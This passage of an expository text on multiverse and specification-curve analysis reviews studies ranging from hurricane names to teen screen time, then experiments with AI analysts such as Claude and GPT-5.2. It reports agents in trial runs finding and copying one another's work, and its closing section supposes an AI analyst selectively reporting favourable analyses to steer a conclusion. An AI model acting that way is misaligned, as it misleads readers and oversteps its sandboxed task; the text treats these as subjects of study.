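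The first multiverse was built without judging the options. It combined 19 ways of using the inflammation markers, singly or together, with all 16 possible sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, making 1,216 paths. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27 per cent were significant. Someone who relied on the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

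Half of these paths adjusted for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in this simulation. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because of depression. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression, which cancels out the real positive one. Other paths relied on a single weak marker or did not adjust for age, which affected both inflammation and depression.

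The authors then chose the options on principled grounds. They kept two combinations of markers and three rules for outliers, and adjusted for age and pain but not for fatigue or the genetic factor. All six paths gave significant estimates, between 0.14 and 0.16. These were below 0.20 because even the combined markers measured inflammation imperfectly.

This success depended partly on knowing how the data had been generated. Del Giudice and Gangestad acknowledge that a real researcher might not know whether fatigue was a result or a cause of depression. If inflammation led to depression partly by causing fatigue, an analysis of the direct effect should adjust for fatigue. They therefore built a second set of six paths that made this adjustment. The estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01, and none was significant. The two causal theories fit the data equally well, so the researcher would be left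 with two small multiverses that contradict each other. That is still more useful than a median of 0.01, because the researcher would know which assumption needs further research.

### How leaving options out can make a result look robust

The fertility study shows the opposite danger, that narrowing the set of analyses can make an effect look more robust. The full multiverse for religiosity in the second survey had 210 paths, of which 88 were significant. But a researcher could make a good case for a smaller set. Women who are dating are not in a committed relationship, so the analysis should count them as single or drop them. Days 15 and 16 of the cycle are hard to classify, so the analysis should use only the two definitions of fertility that leave a gap there. These rules leave 56 paths, and 52 of them have p-values below 0.05 in the printed grid. The researcher could then report that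 the effect was significant in 93 per cent of defensible analyses.

A sceptic could argue instead that an analysis shouldn't discard women because of where they are in their cycle, and use only the definition that compares days 9 to 17 with all other days, which Durante used in a later paper. This leaves 42 paths, of which two or three are significant, depending on how one rounded p-value is read. Both researchers would have run every path in their sets and reported all the results truthfully.

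Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a multiverse analysis by Julia Stern and colleagues, which found no robust evidence that women's preferences for men's bodies change over the menstrual cycle. Stern's team used five physical cues of upper-body strength. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that only two of the cues independently predicted how physically dominant the men looked, and that combining those two gave larger effects. This is a reasonable point about measurement, but they were also defending their own work, since Stern's paper was a commentary on an article by Gangestad, Del Giudice and others. A researcher protecting a favoured result could make the same kind of argument, so readers have to judge it on its merits.

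### Asking other researchers

One way to limit this freedom is to let other people choose the options. Heyman and colleagues tried this in a study of word recognition. People recognise the word "dog" faster after seeing "cat" than after an unrelated word, and the size of this boost varies between word pairs. The researchers wanted to know whether pairs that give a large boost in English also do so in German, and had data from 8,808 people and 1,000 matched pairs.

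They collected options for processing the data from 34 papers and from a survey of researchers in the wider project that had gathered the data. The survey yielded 64 responses, after they discarded three whose respondents had relied on ChatGPT. They listed 18 forks with two to 25 options each, which gave 1,703,116,800 paths. In a second survey, 56 of these researchers marked each option as appropriate or inappropriate, ranked the ones they accepted and put the steps in order.

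Heyman and colleagues analysed the answers in two ways. They first ran each researcher's preferred path, as if this were a many-analysts study. The 53 usable paths gave correlations between English and German from 0.20 to 0.33. They then kept every option that at least 29 of the 56 researchers had accepted and ran all the combinations. This gave 11,520 paths, which they ran with the steps in two different orders. The correlations ranged only from 0.27 to 0.31. Every path in both analyses gave a significant result.

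The larger set of paths gave a much narrower range of results, partly because of the vote. Many of the lowest correlations among the preferred paths came from researchers who had used a particular test to remove participants with unusual patterns of reaction times. Most of their colleagues did not endorse this test, so the multiverse did not include it. A vote removes eccentric choices, but it would also remove a better method that only a minority of specialists knew about. Excluding the test hardly matters here, since the correlation was positive either way, but a similar exclusion could determine the conclusion if the result were close to zero.

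The researchers also voted on whether each option was appropriate, which is closer to asking whether it is defensible than whether it is equivalent to the others. They did not vote on whole paths, and even among the 53 preferred paths, each based on one person's choices, 20 contained an inconsistency or ambiguity in the order of the steps.

### The freedom one level up

A multiverse analysis prevents analysts from reporting only one favourable path, but they can still choose a favourable set of paths. In the school example, an analyst who keeps at least one option at each of the six forks can form at least 19,845 different sets from the 288 paths. Gelman and Loken's argument applies here too. If the analyst has seen the results and would have chosen a different set for different data, the share of significant paths depends on the data through both the results and the choice of paths.

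Crowdsourcing reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Heyman and colleagues still had to make several decisions, including how to group and word the options, how to turn descriptions into code, and how many votes an option needed. They suggest preregistering some of these, such as the voting threshold. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the multiverse and the reasoning behind it. Neither step can add a fork that nobody thought of. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) try to address this problem in *ForkSCOPE* by extracting forks from the code of many AI analysts.

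Del Giudice and Gangestad answer the worry about cherry-picking by requiring researchers to justify each decision with theory or evidence, and they show how to do this without looking at the result. In their simulation, they checked the suspect blood marker against the other markers and the genetic factor, but not against depression, so the check could not systematically favour a larger effect. Written reasons alone are a weaker safeguard, because researchers can give good ones for both the 56-path and 42-path versions of the fertility study. Publishing the results of the excluded paths protects readers more. Steegen and colleagues printed all 210 p-values for religiosity, so readers who disagree with their list can remove the options they reject and count again.

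## Specification-curve analysis

Steegen and colleagues found that 88 of 210 paths gave a significant link between fertility and religiosity, but they could not tell whether 88 was more than chance would produce. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a test for this. It plots the estimates from all the specifications as a single curve, called the specification curve, and compares the whole curve with those that would appear if there were no effect.

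An earlier version, *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), sets three conditions for including a specification. It has to fit the theory, be statistically valid as far as the researcher can tell, and not duplicate another specification in the set. For example, the logarithms of *x* + 1 and *x* + 1.1 are nearly the same variable, so only one should be included. Without this last condition, a researcher could fill the set with near-copies of a favourite analysis. Choosing the set otherwise raises the same difficulties as in any multiverse analysis.

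### Reading the curve

The upper panel of the plot shows a dot for each estimate, in order from lowest to highest. Below each dot, the lower panel marks the choices behind that estimate, with one row for each option. The twelve paths in the school's grid make a very small curve. The top row again gives each estimate divided by its standard error.

| | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.35 |
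|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor attenders tutored | ● | ● | | | | | ● | ● | | | | |
| Poor attenders left out | | | ● | ● | | | | | ● | | ● | |
| Poor attenders untutored | | | | | ● | ● | | | | ● | | ● |
| Outcome: pass | | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | |
| Outcome: mark | ● | | ● | | ● | | | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Adjusted for last year's mark | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | |
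| Not adjusted | | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

All twelve values are positive, and the four significant ones are at the right-hand end. In the lower rows, dots that bunch together suggest that a choice influences the result. The adjusted paths fill the left half and the unadjusted paths fill the right half, as expected for the most influential fork, while the dots for passes and marks are scattered across the table. The upward slope of a specification curve is uninformative in itself, because any list of different numbers rises when sorted from lowest to highest.

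### Hurricanes with female names

In 2014, Kiju Jung and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths. They reasoned that people find these storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. *PNAS* then published four critical letters, which disagreed about the right analysis. One letter proposed adding a term for the combination of a storm's intensity and the damage it caused, while another argued that damage should not be in the model.

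Simonsohn and colleagues identified the following options, including the original ones:

| Fork | Options |
|---|---|
| How many of the deadliest storms to drop | 3 (none, one or two) |
| How many of the most damaging storms to drop | 4 (none to three) |
| How to measure femininity | 2 (a rating from 1 to 11, or simply male or female) |
| Which model to fit | 2 (a model for counts, or ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths) |
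| How to measure damage | 2 (dollars or their logarithm) |
| Where to look for the effect | 6 (in all storms alike, or growing with damage, alone or alongside one of four measures of intensity) |
| How to adjust for time | 3 (not at all, by year, or before and after 1979) |

These options multiply to 1,728 specifications. That total requires all twelve combinations of the first two forks. The supplement to the 2020 paper lists only six of them, but the example code for the R package multiverse includes all twelve.

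Jung and colleagues dropped Hurricane Katrina, which killed 1,833 people, and Hurricane Audrey, which killed 416. Both have female names, so dropping them did not obviously favour the hypothesis. But they did so after running the regressions with both storms included, explaining that the death counts varied too much for the model to fit well. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that a textbook by one of Jung's co-authors suggests 35 ways to deal with that problem.

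Across the 1,728 specifications in the 2015 version, the estimated effect of a female name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. The estimate was in the predicted direction in 1,704 specifications but significant in only 37. The lower panel showed that negative estimates arose only from unusual combinations of choices, such as ordinary regression with the logarithm of damage and no adjustment for year. To keep the plot readable, Simonsohn and colleagues drew only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and 200 random ones from the rest. Each extreme group therefore fills a sixth of the plot but contains only 3 per cent of the specifications.

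They remark that *PNAS* could have printed nearly 1,700 critical letters, each with a different non-significant specification, and 37 replies. With the curve, readers also don't need to decide which critic was right, because even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant.

### Why the results are not independent votes

The 1,704 to 24 count is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the specifications use nearly the same storms. If a few deadly storms happened to get female names, almost every specification would show more deaths from female-named storms.

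The school's data show how misleading it is to treat such results as independent. A standard way to combine K z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) is

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_K) / √K

If the tests were independent and tutoring did nothing, *Z* would have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the twelve values is only 2.35, but they add up to 18.58, so *Z* is 5.4 and the p-value would be less than one in ten million.

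If every pair of tests has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of *Z* is √(1 + (K − 1)ρ) instead of 1. At a correlation of 0.8, this is 3.1 for twelve tests. The school's *Z* is only 1.7 of these standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Adding more specifications hardly helps, because at this correlation the average of even a million z-scores is no more precise than the average of 1.25 independent ones.

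Real specifications aren't all equally correlated, and no simple formula covers a mixture of models. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore use resampling to find out what curves look like when there is no effect.

### Testing the whole curve

The joint null hypothesis is that the true effect is zero in every specification. The test has five steps:

1. Create a dataset in which the joint null hypothesis is true.
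2. Run every specification on it.
3. Reduce the resulting curve to one number, such as the median estimate.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least several hundred times.
5. Calculate the same number for the real curve. The p-value is the share of artificial curves that are at least as extreme.

The first step depends on how the data arose. In an experiment, the researcher shuffles the column that records who got which treatment. Shuffling hurricane names, for example, breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else about the storms unchanged.

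If nobody assigned the treatment at random, the researcher removes the estimated effect from the data. The guide to the R package specr, *Inference with specification curve analysis*, gives the formula for specification *k*:

*y\*ₖ* = *yₖ* − *bₖxₖ*

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* is the treatment or other predictor, and *b* is the estimated effect. If one specification estimates that tutoring adds three marks, the analyst subtracts three marks from every tutored pupil's score, and the same specification then estimates an effect of zero. The analyst next draws 200 pupils at random from the 200 in the data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and reruns every specification on those pupils. Using the same pupils for every specification preserves the correlations between the specifications' estimates. This version does not work for logistic regression, because subtracting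 a fraction from a binary outcome, such as pass or fail, leaves a value that is no longer binary.

HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis* lists the three numbers that the 2020 paper uses to summarise a curve: the median estimate, the share of specifications with a significant result in the predicted direction, and the average z-score. If nobody predicted a direction, the researcher can use whichever sign most estimates have.

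In an example with 24 specifications, specr shows how much these numbers can vary by chance. When the true effect was zero, the number of significant positive results was between 0 and 10 in 95 per cent of resamples. The combined *Z* ranged from −7.6 to 6.9; if the tests had been independent, it would have stayed between about −2 and 2.

The joint test can also remain accurate when the individual models are poor. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated counts that had no link to a predictor and did not follow the Poisson distribution, then analysed them with Poisson regression, using five imperfect measures of the predictor. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40 per cent of the time, while the joint test stayed at or just above 5 per cent. The resampled data violate the model's assumptions in the same way as the real data, so the comparison remains fair. But the test depends on correct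 code. An early version of specr refitted the models on too many rows, which made its p-values too small, and the developers advise anyone who used it to recalculate their results.

The 2015 version includes tests of the hurricane claim and of two findings from an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and randomly gave each one a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha, or another name, such as Emily. The analysis of this experiment used 90 specifications, which combined two models, three samples and fifteen measures of résumé quality.

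| Claim | Median estimate | In the predicted direction | In that direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-named hurricanes kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.03) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

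Of 500 datasets with shuffled hurricane names, 425 gave at least 37 significant results, so the real names produced no more significant results than random ones would. The split of 1,704 to 24 was not unusual either.

The callback finding holds up well, although the agreement on direction adds little evidence. All 90 estimates had the same sign, but the p-value for that agreement is 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so all 90 estimates must also have shared a sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. Under an older standard, which they trace to Leamer, a result is robust only if every model gives a significant estimate. The callback finding would fail that standard because five specifications were not significant.

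The third claim passes on one measure and fails on two. They fairly call it weak, but a researcher could have reported only the median. The choice of summary measure is therefore another forking path, and researchers should make it before seeing the results.

Shuffling also assumes that any storm could have received any name. This was not true of the hurricanes, because male and female names were not both in use until 1979. If storms before and after that date differed in deadliness, the effect of a name would be mixed up with the effect of the period. Shuffling names only within each period would have avoided this problem.

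### Teenagers and digital technology

The method soon became part of a dispute over whether phones and social media harm teenagers. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford applied it to large surveys that earlier researchers had used to study technology and well-being. According to *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, which reports a later randomised trial, the surveys covered about 350,000 people, and Orben and Przybylski found a small negative association between technology use and adolescent well-being.

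In a single sample of that size, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.0017, so even a correlation of 0.005 would be significant. We therefore learn very little from rejecting the joint null hypothesis in such data, and the argument was about the size of the effect.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020), in *Underestimating digital media harm*, objected that the choice of specifications had diluted the effect. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made a similar complaint about another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used teenagers' time-use diaries. They wrote that six analytic decisions had substantially reduced the association. One was to rely only on linear correlations, which can miss a harm that appears mainly among heavy users. In a simple graph of the same data, they found that twice as many heavy users of social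 media as light users were depressed, and the pattern was clearest among girls.

The same data can show both a doubled rate of depression and a small correlation. If 10 per cent of teenagers are heavy users, and 20 per cent of heavy users are depressed compared with 10 per cent of other teenagers, the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.10. The doubling may matter more to a parent, and the correlation to a researcher trying to explain why some teenagers are unhappier than others.

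*Beyond Screen Time* also gives some support to the complaint about dilution, because a median across all its specifications would hide differences between activities. The study ran 540 specifications on adolescents' smartphone use and later mental health, 27 for each of 20 types of use. For watching television, the median coefficient was 0.14 and 24 of the 27 specifications were significant. For online courses, the median was 0.01 and none was significant.

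Orben and Przybylski (2020) replied in the same journal and included plots of well-being against both overall technology use and listening to music. Their view that the effects are small also has support from a study that followed adolescents over time, *Social media’s enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, in which Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) described the effects of social media as "small at best". But they also found that the effects differed by gender and depended on the method of analysis, which partly supports the critics.

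The two sides were partly estimating different things. A curve that pools all technology use, for boys and girls together, can show that the average association is small without ruling out a larger one between heavy social media use and depression in girls. Separate curves for each activity and each sex would test for that larger association more directly.

### What rejecting the joint null leaves open

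If the test rejects the joint null hypothesis, at least one specification has a true coefficient other than zero. The test does not show which one, or which specification answers the research question. If the school's whole curve were significant, that could be due entirely to the six unadjusted paths, which may be biased.

The test also does not rule out a bias that affects every specification. Subtracting an estimated effect from observational data removes both the real effect and any bias in the estimate. The artificial curves therefore contain neither, while the real curve contains both, so bias alone can make the test significant. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show that models that omit other influences on mental health can lead to biased conclusions. Causation may also run in both directions. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski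 found that social media use and life satisfaction affected each other over time, and a survey that questions each teenager only once cannot separate the two effects.

An effect may exist even when the joint test fails to reject the null, because poor specifications can pull the median towards zero, as they did in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation of inflammation and depression. The developers of specr hesitated to add the joint test because they feared that people would run it on specifications that were not equivalent. They added it only after frequent requests.

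Researchers may also want to know which individual specifications are significant after allowing for all the others they tried. Girardi and colleagues developed a method for this called post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA). *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes how it works. In each specification, every observation pulls the estimate up or down. If there is no effect, either direction is equally likely, so the method flips the directions at random many times and recalculates the test statistic for every specification.

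One way to combine the statistics is to record the largest one, ignoring its sign, after each round of flips. A specification is then significant if its real statistic, also ignoring its sign, exceeds 95 per cent of these maximums. A researcher can therefore pick any specification that passes, even after seeing all the results, without raising the overall false-positive rate above about 5 per cent. The approximation improves with sample size. If every pair of the school's twelve paths had a correlation of 0.8, the cut-off would be about 2.55 instead of 1.96, and none of the paths would pass. PIMA also works with logistic regression.

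PIMAX extends PIMA to mixed-effects models, which let groups such as school classes or referees have their own baselines. An earlier method could test one such model by summarising each group and then flipping signs, but it did not account for the researcher's choice among many models. Neither PIMA nor PIMAX corrects a biased specification or measures, as the m-value does, how unusual a published result is among the defensible ones.

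## How AI analysts differ when no answer is preferred

An AI analyst is a language model connected to software that lets it read files and run code. It receives a dataset, a question and instructions for the report. The model writes code, the software runs it and sends back the output or an error message, and the model uses this to write the next piece of code. This repeats until the model has written its report. Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 such analysts in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*. A typical first attempt took 53 minutes and cost about $3.

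An AI analyst faces the same forks as a person, and the option it takes depends partly on chance. A language model writes text in small pieces, picking each one at random from the likely continuations. One run may write "dollar volume" where another writes "share volume", and the rest of the analysis builds on that choice. Training determines how likely each continuation is, so different models tend to make different choices. The choice also depends on how the question is worded. For example, "Did daily trading volume change over time?" lets the analyst count either shares or dollars. Fixing the estimand, as in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removes that ambiguity, but the analyst still has to choose the variables, the model and the standard errors.

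*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one analysis task at four temperature settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely text. The study found that two AI analysts could reach different conclusions from the same data. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, so the result may not hold for analysts that can revise their work.

### 150 agents and one stock-market fund

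Gao and Xiao, at the University of Texas at Dallas, modelled their experiment on the human finance study. They ran 100 copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 of its Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The data covered every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. For each of six questions, the agent had to propose a measure and estimate its average yearly change. The instructions did not favour a rise or a fall.

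Each agent worked in a sealed container because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's work. Differences between copies of the same model therefore came only from random sampling.

| What might have changed | Median estimate (% a year) | Nonstandard error (points) | Most influential fork | Nonstandard error within each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 1.45 to 2.74 |
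| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Raw values or logarithms | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Raw values or logarithms | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out six agents with a rare measure |

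The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. The instructions gave no exact definition of trading volume. The 90 agents that measured it in dollars found growth of about 6.1 per cent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6 per cent a year. Both answers are right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the decade and investors traded fewer shares for more money. The two groups had different estimands, as with signing up for tutoring and attending it.

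The nonstandard error of 10.69 points is the gap between these two groups, because each contained more than a quarter of the agents. Only 10 of the 50 Opus agents counted shares, so an experiment with Opus alone would probably have given a small fraction of that figure, even though a fifth of its agents would still have found a fall.

The disagreement about market efficiency was less benign. If prices follow a random walk, the correlation between successive price changes, called the autocorrelation, is zero. The variance of price changes also grows in proportion to time, so the variance over five minutes should be five times the variance over one minute. The variance ratio tests this. Among agents that used autocorrelation, the median was +1.6 per cent a year for those that took its absolute value and −0.6 per cent for those that kept its sign.

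Gao and Xiao treat this as a computational choice, but a strict reviewer could reject the signed autocorrelation as a measure of market efficiency. If the autocorrelation goes from −0.02 to −0.04, its signed value falls, but the market has become less efficient because the autocorrelation is further from zero. Some of the spread may therefore come from a poor choice that many agents made rather than from differences between equally good choices.

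### Each model has its own habits

Sonnet and Opus differed significantly in their estimates for all six questions, and their choices show why.

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: autocorrelation | 87% | 0% |
| Efficiency: variance ratio | 13% | 100% |
| Quoted spread: raw values, not logarithms | 90% | 14% |
| Realized spread: every trade counts equally | 79% | 18% |
| Volume: dollars, not shares | 50% | 80% |
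| Daily data | 93% | 72% |

Under the same sampling process, every Opus run measured efficiency the same way, but Sonnet's runs split evenly on how to measure volume. A researcher who ran Sonnet once would have been equally likely to report that trading grew or that it shrank.

In a follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave the same task to 35 agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex models. Their results on the well-defined questions closely matched those of the Claude agents, with each group finding a median fall in the quoted spread of 6.2 per cent a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, and the group's nonstandard error for volume was only 1.7 points. So Codex agents usually found that trading volume fell, while Opus agents usually found that it rose. The choice of model is therefore another fork in the analysis, and a single report doesn't show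 what a different model would have found.

All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a time trend. None averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, the most common method among the human finance teams (58 per cent). Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged the agents to fit trends, because they asked for an average change per year and gave an example of one.

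### Peer review and imitation

The agents then revised their work twice. Before the first revision, each received written reviews from two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus. Before the second, all the agents saw the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest.

| Nonstandard error (points) | Working alone | After AI reviews | After seeing the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
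| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews left the spread of estimates almost unchanged, although 42 per cent of the agents changed a measure in response. For market efficiency, 39 per cent moved closer to the median estimate and 43 per cent moved away from it. Each agent had received different criticisms, so the changes had no common direction. In the human finance study, by contrast, the spread narrowed gradually over four stages of feedback.

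The top reports had a much larger effect. Where agents using the same kind of measure converged, their nonstandard error fell by 80 to 99 per cent. For price impact, four of the five reports measured how far the price moved after each trade. The fifth used the Amihud ratio, which compares price movements with the amount of money traded. Of the 60 agents that had used this ratio, 58 abandoned it.

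That switch could have been sensible, because the question asked about the impact of trades. The changes for trading volume are harder to defend. Two of the top reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, yet the overall spread did not change. Agents with a good reason to prefer dollars would probably not have switched to shares while others were switching from shares to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without judging which measure was better.

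This also changes how to interpret the 80 to 99 per cent falls. Among agents measuring volume in dollars, the nonstandard error fell by 97 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.007 points. But only four of the 45 agents in the final group had used dollar volume from the start. The other 41 had switched from share volume and mostly copied the same method, so the fall doesn't show that the original analysts came to agree.

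The spread of estimates widened for two questions. For market efficiency, many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports. Those that kept the sign of its deviation from 1 found a rise of about 5.5 per cent a year, while those that took the absolute value found almost no change. For volatility, 96 per cent of agents copied a separate adjustment for 2020 and 2022, which only 1 per cent had used before. After the adjustment, the median trend fell from about 3 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent for agents using raw values and 1.2 per cent for those using logarithms.

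The volatility result shows that agreement after imitation is weak evidence. Almost every agent lowered its estimate because of a choice in the top reports, so the new estimates are not 150 independent pieces of evidence for a smaller trend. The agents could have copied a mistake in those five reports just as readily. AI reviewers chose the reports, and Gao and Xiao did not test whether the reviewers favoured their own model's habits. There is some sign that the reviewers' preferences mattered. For volume, they gave higher scores to reports that used dollars, so the best-rated third of the first reports had a nonstandard error of 0.82 points, compared with 10.60 for the worst-rated third.

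### GPT-5.2 and the human finance teams

Gao and Xiao could not compare their agents directly with people, because no human teams had analysed the SPY data. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, made that comparison using the data and hypotheses from the 164 human finance teams' study. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model 158 times. A confidentiality agreement stopped them from sending the trading records to the model, so it received only the instructions and a description of the data. The model wrote the code, a local computer ran it, and the model corrected it if it failed. The model's choices could therefore hardly depend on patterns in the data, which rules out most forking paths in Gelman and Loken's sense.

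The runs still differed from one another, but they used far fewer paths than the human teams. For market efficiency, the main choices were:

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a time trend to the raw values | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Use daily data | 32% | 1% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop the opening or closing period | 24% | 0% |
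| Use the variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

The wording of the instructions alone cannot explain why every run fitted a time trend, because the human teams worked from the same instructions, though models may follow such cues more closely than people do. In slides on the study, Huang and colleagues report that three other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) made similar choices on this hypothesis. GPT-5.2 also tended to make the same combinations of choices across forks, which further narrowed the set of paths.

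Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates are generally less dispersed than human ones. Their figures support this better for the extremes than for the middle of the distribution. The range covering the middle 80 per cent of estimates was narrower for GPT-5.2 than for the human analysts on five of the six hypotheses, but the nonstandard error was clearly smaller on only three. It was the same on one, slightly larger on another (8.4 points against 7.5), and about five times as large on the last (4.1 against 0.8).

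That last hypothesis concerned the share of clients' trades that used market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. A tenth of the GPT-5.2 runs estimated that this share grew by 120 per cent a year or more, while the human median was close to zero. A share cannot more than double every year for 17 years unless it starts near zero, so these estimates seem more likely to come from coding mistakes or confusion over units than from defensible choices. The result also counts against Gao and Xiao's suggestion that the spread among AI analysts is a lower bound on the spread among people.

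The contrast becomes much stronger in a second comparison, in which Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest path on a fixed list of forks and used that path's estimate instead. The AI spread was then smaller on all six hypotheses and zero on two, including the one about market orders. But this step removes every difference that is not on the list, and such differences can be common. Balaji and colleagues note that in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, about a third of 1,120 recovered choices fell outside a fixed list.

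In *AI "Errors"*, an "error" is a departure from the human results, not necessarily a mistake. O'Donovan (2026) stressed this definition in his slides discussing the study at a forum in Singapore in June 2026. Menkveld (2026) accepts in a post with the same title that using human results as the gold standard "can be debated". One departure was probably an improvement. No GPT-5.2 run averaged daily relative changes, which can badly bias a yearly trend. Huang and colleagues trace many of the extreme human estimates to teams that did.

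Even without that bias, the agreement among AI analysts isn't necessarily reliable. For the more complex hypotheses, the AI estimates were also centred on different values from the human ones, and the gap remained when Huang and colleagues kept only the eight human teams with the best credentials, code and reviews. Either group could be closer to the truth, and the narrower spread of the AI estimates doesn't show which.

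### Whether automated papers show p-hacking

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich already uses AI agents to produce whole economics papers. *Claude Code 35*, a short notice in Digital Humanities Now, describes an analysis of 651 of these papers, in which the analyst sent them to OpenAI to study their rhetoric. The title raises the question of whether the agents p-hack, but the notice gives no finding on this.

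One could look for p-hacking by collecting the p-values for the papers' main claims and checking whether too many fall just below 0.05. The lab's logs would be a better source, if it kept them. Gao and Xiao recorded every command their agents ran, and a record like that would show how many analyses an agent tried before it wrote its paper.

AI analysts also make forking paths easier to study, because an experimenter can shuffle the treatment labels, rerun the same agent many times and see whether its choices change. The share of these runs in which the agent reports a significant effect would estimate the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, including any choices that depend on the data.

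### Agreement among copies and between models

Agreement among many runs of one model is better evidence of the model's habits than of the finding's strength. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, and the researcher would probably have learned nothing about autocorrelation from another thousand. Repeated runs are still useful at forks where a model's choices vary, as Sonnet's did on volume, because they show that a single run would have been misleading. But a fork where every run makes the same choice adds nothing to the spread of results, however much that choice affects the answer.

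Using several models helps, but their errors may overlap too. In *Taxi* (2026), four models from three companies checked 2,737 warnings from software that looks for security flaws. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, whereas independent errors would have produced about 120 such cases. About half of the shared errors came from one software project whose answer key looks doubtful. Without that project, the figures were 309 and 65. Some warnings are probably hard for any model, so shared training may not explain the whole excess. Whatever the cause, agreement among these four models was much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges would have been.

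How robust a finding appears can also depend on which AI model does the analysis. In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao stopped relying on repeated runs because most runs found the same forks. Instead, they had one agent list the analysis options for a published paper, another judge which were valid, and others run the combinations and check the code. They did this for ten papers from a management journal, which cost $28 to $96 per paper, then repeated the whole process with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

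The two assessments reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the others, the published result was significant in 10 per cent of the original assessment's specifications and 46 per cent of the repeat's. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for different trends between groups, which the original assessment did in every specification. For another paper, the figures were 0 and 38 per cent because the models chose different significance tests. A researcher could therefore have made a finding look much more robust by choosing the more favourable of the two models' assessments. In every case that Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an influential fork made the published finding look more robust.

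## How a preferred conclusion steers an AI's analysis

Suppose an AI analyst has some reason to prefer the conclusion that the evening tutoring worked. It can run several defensible analyses and report only one that supports that conclusion, without writing anything false.

### How a true report misleads

Suppose an analysis of the school's data gives a significant result with probability 0.8 if the tutoring works and 0.1 if it does nothing. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 8, and it measures how strongly a significant result supports the claim that the tutoring works. After seeing a significant result, a school governor who initially thought the tutoring was as likely to work as not (odds of 1 to 1) should move to odds of 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

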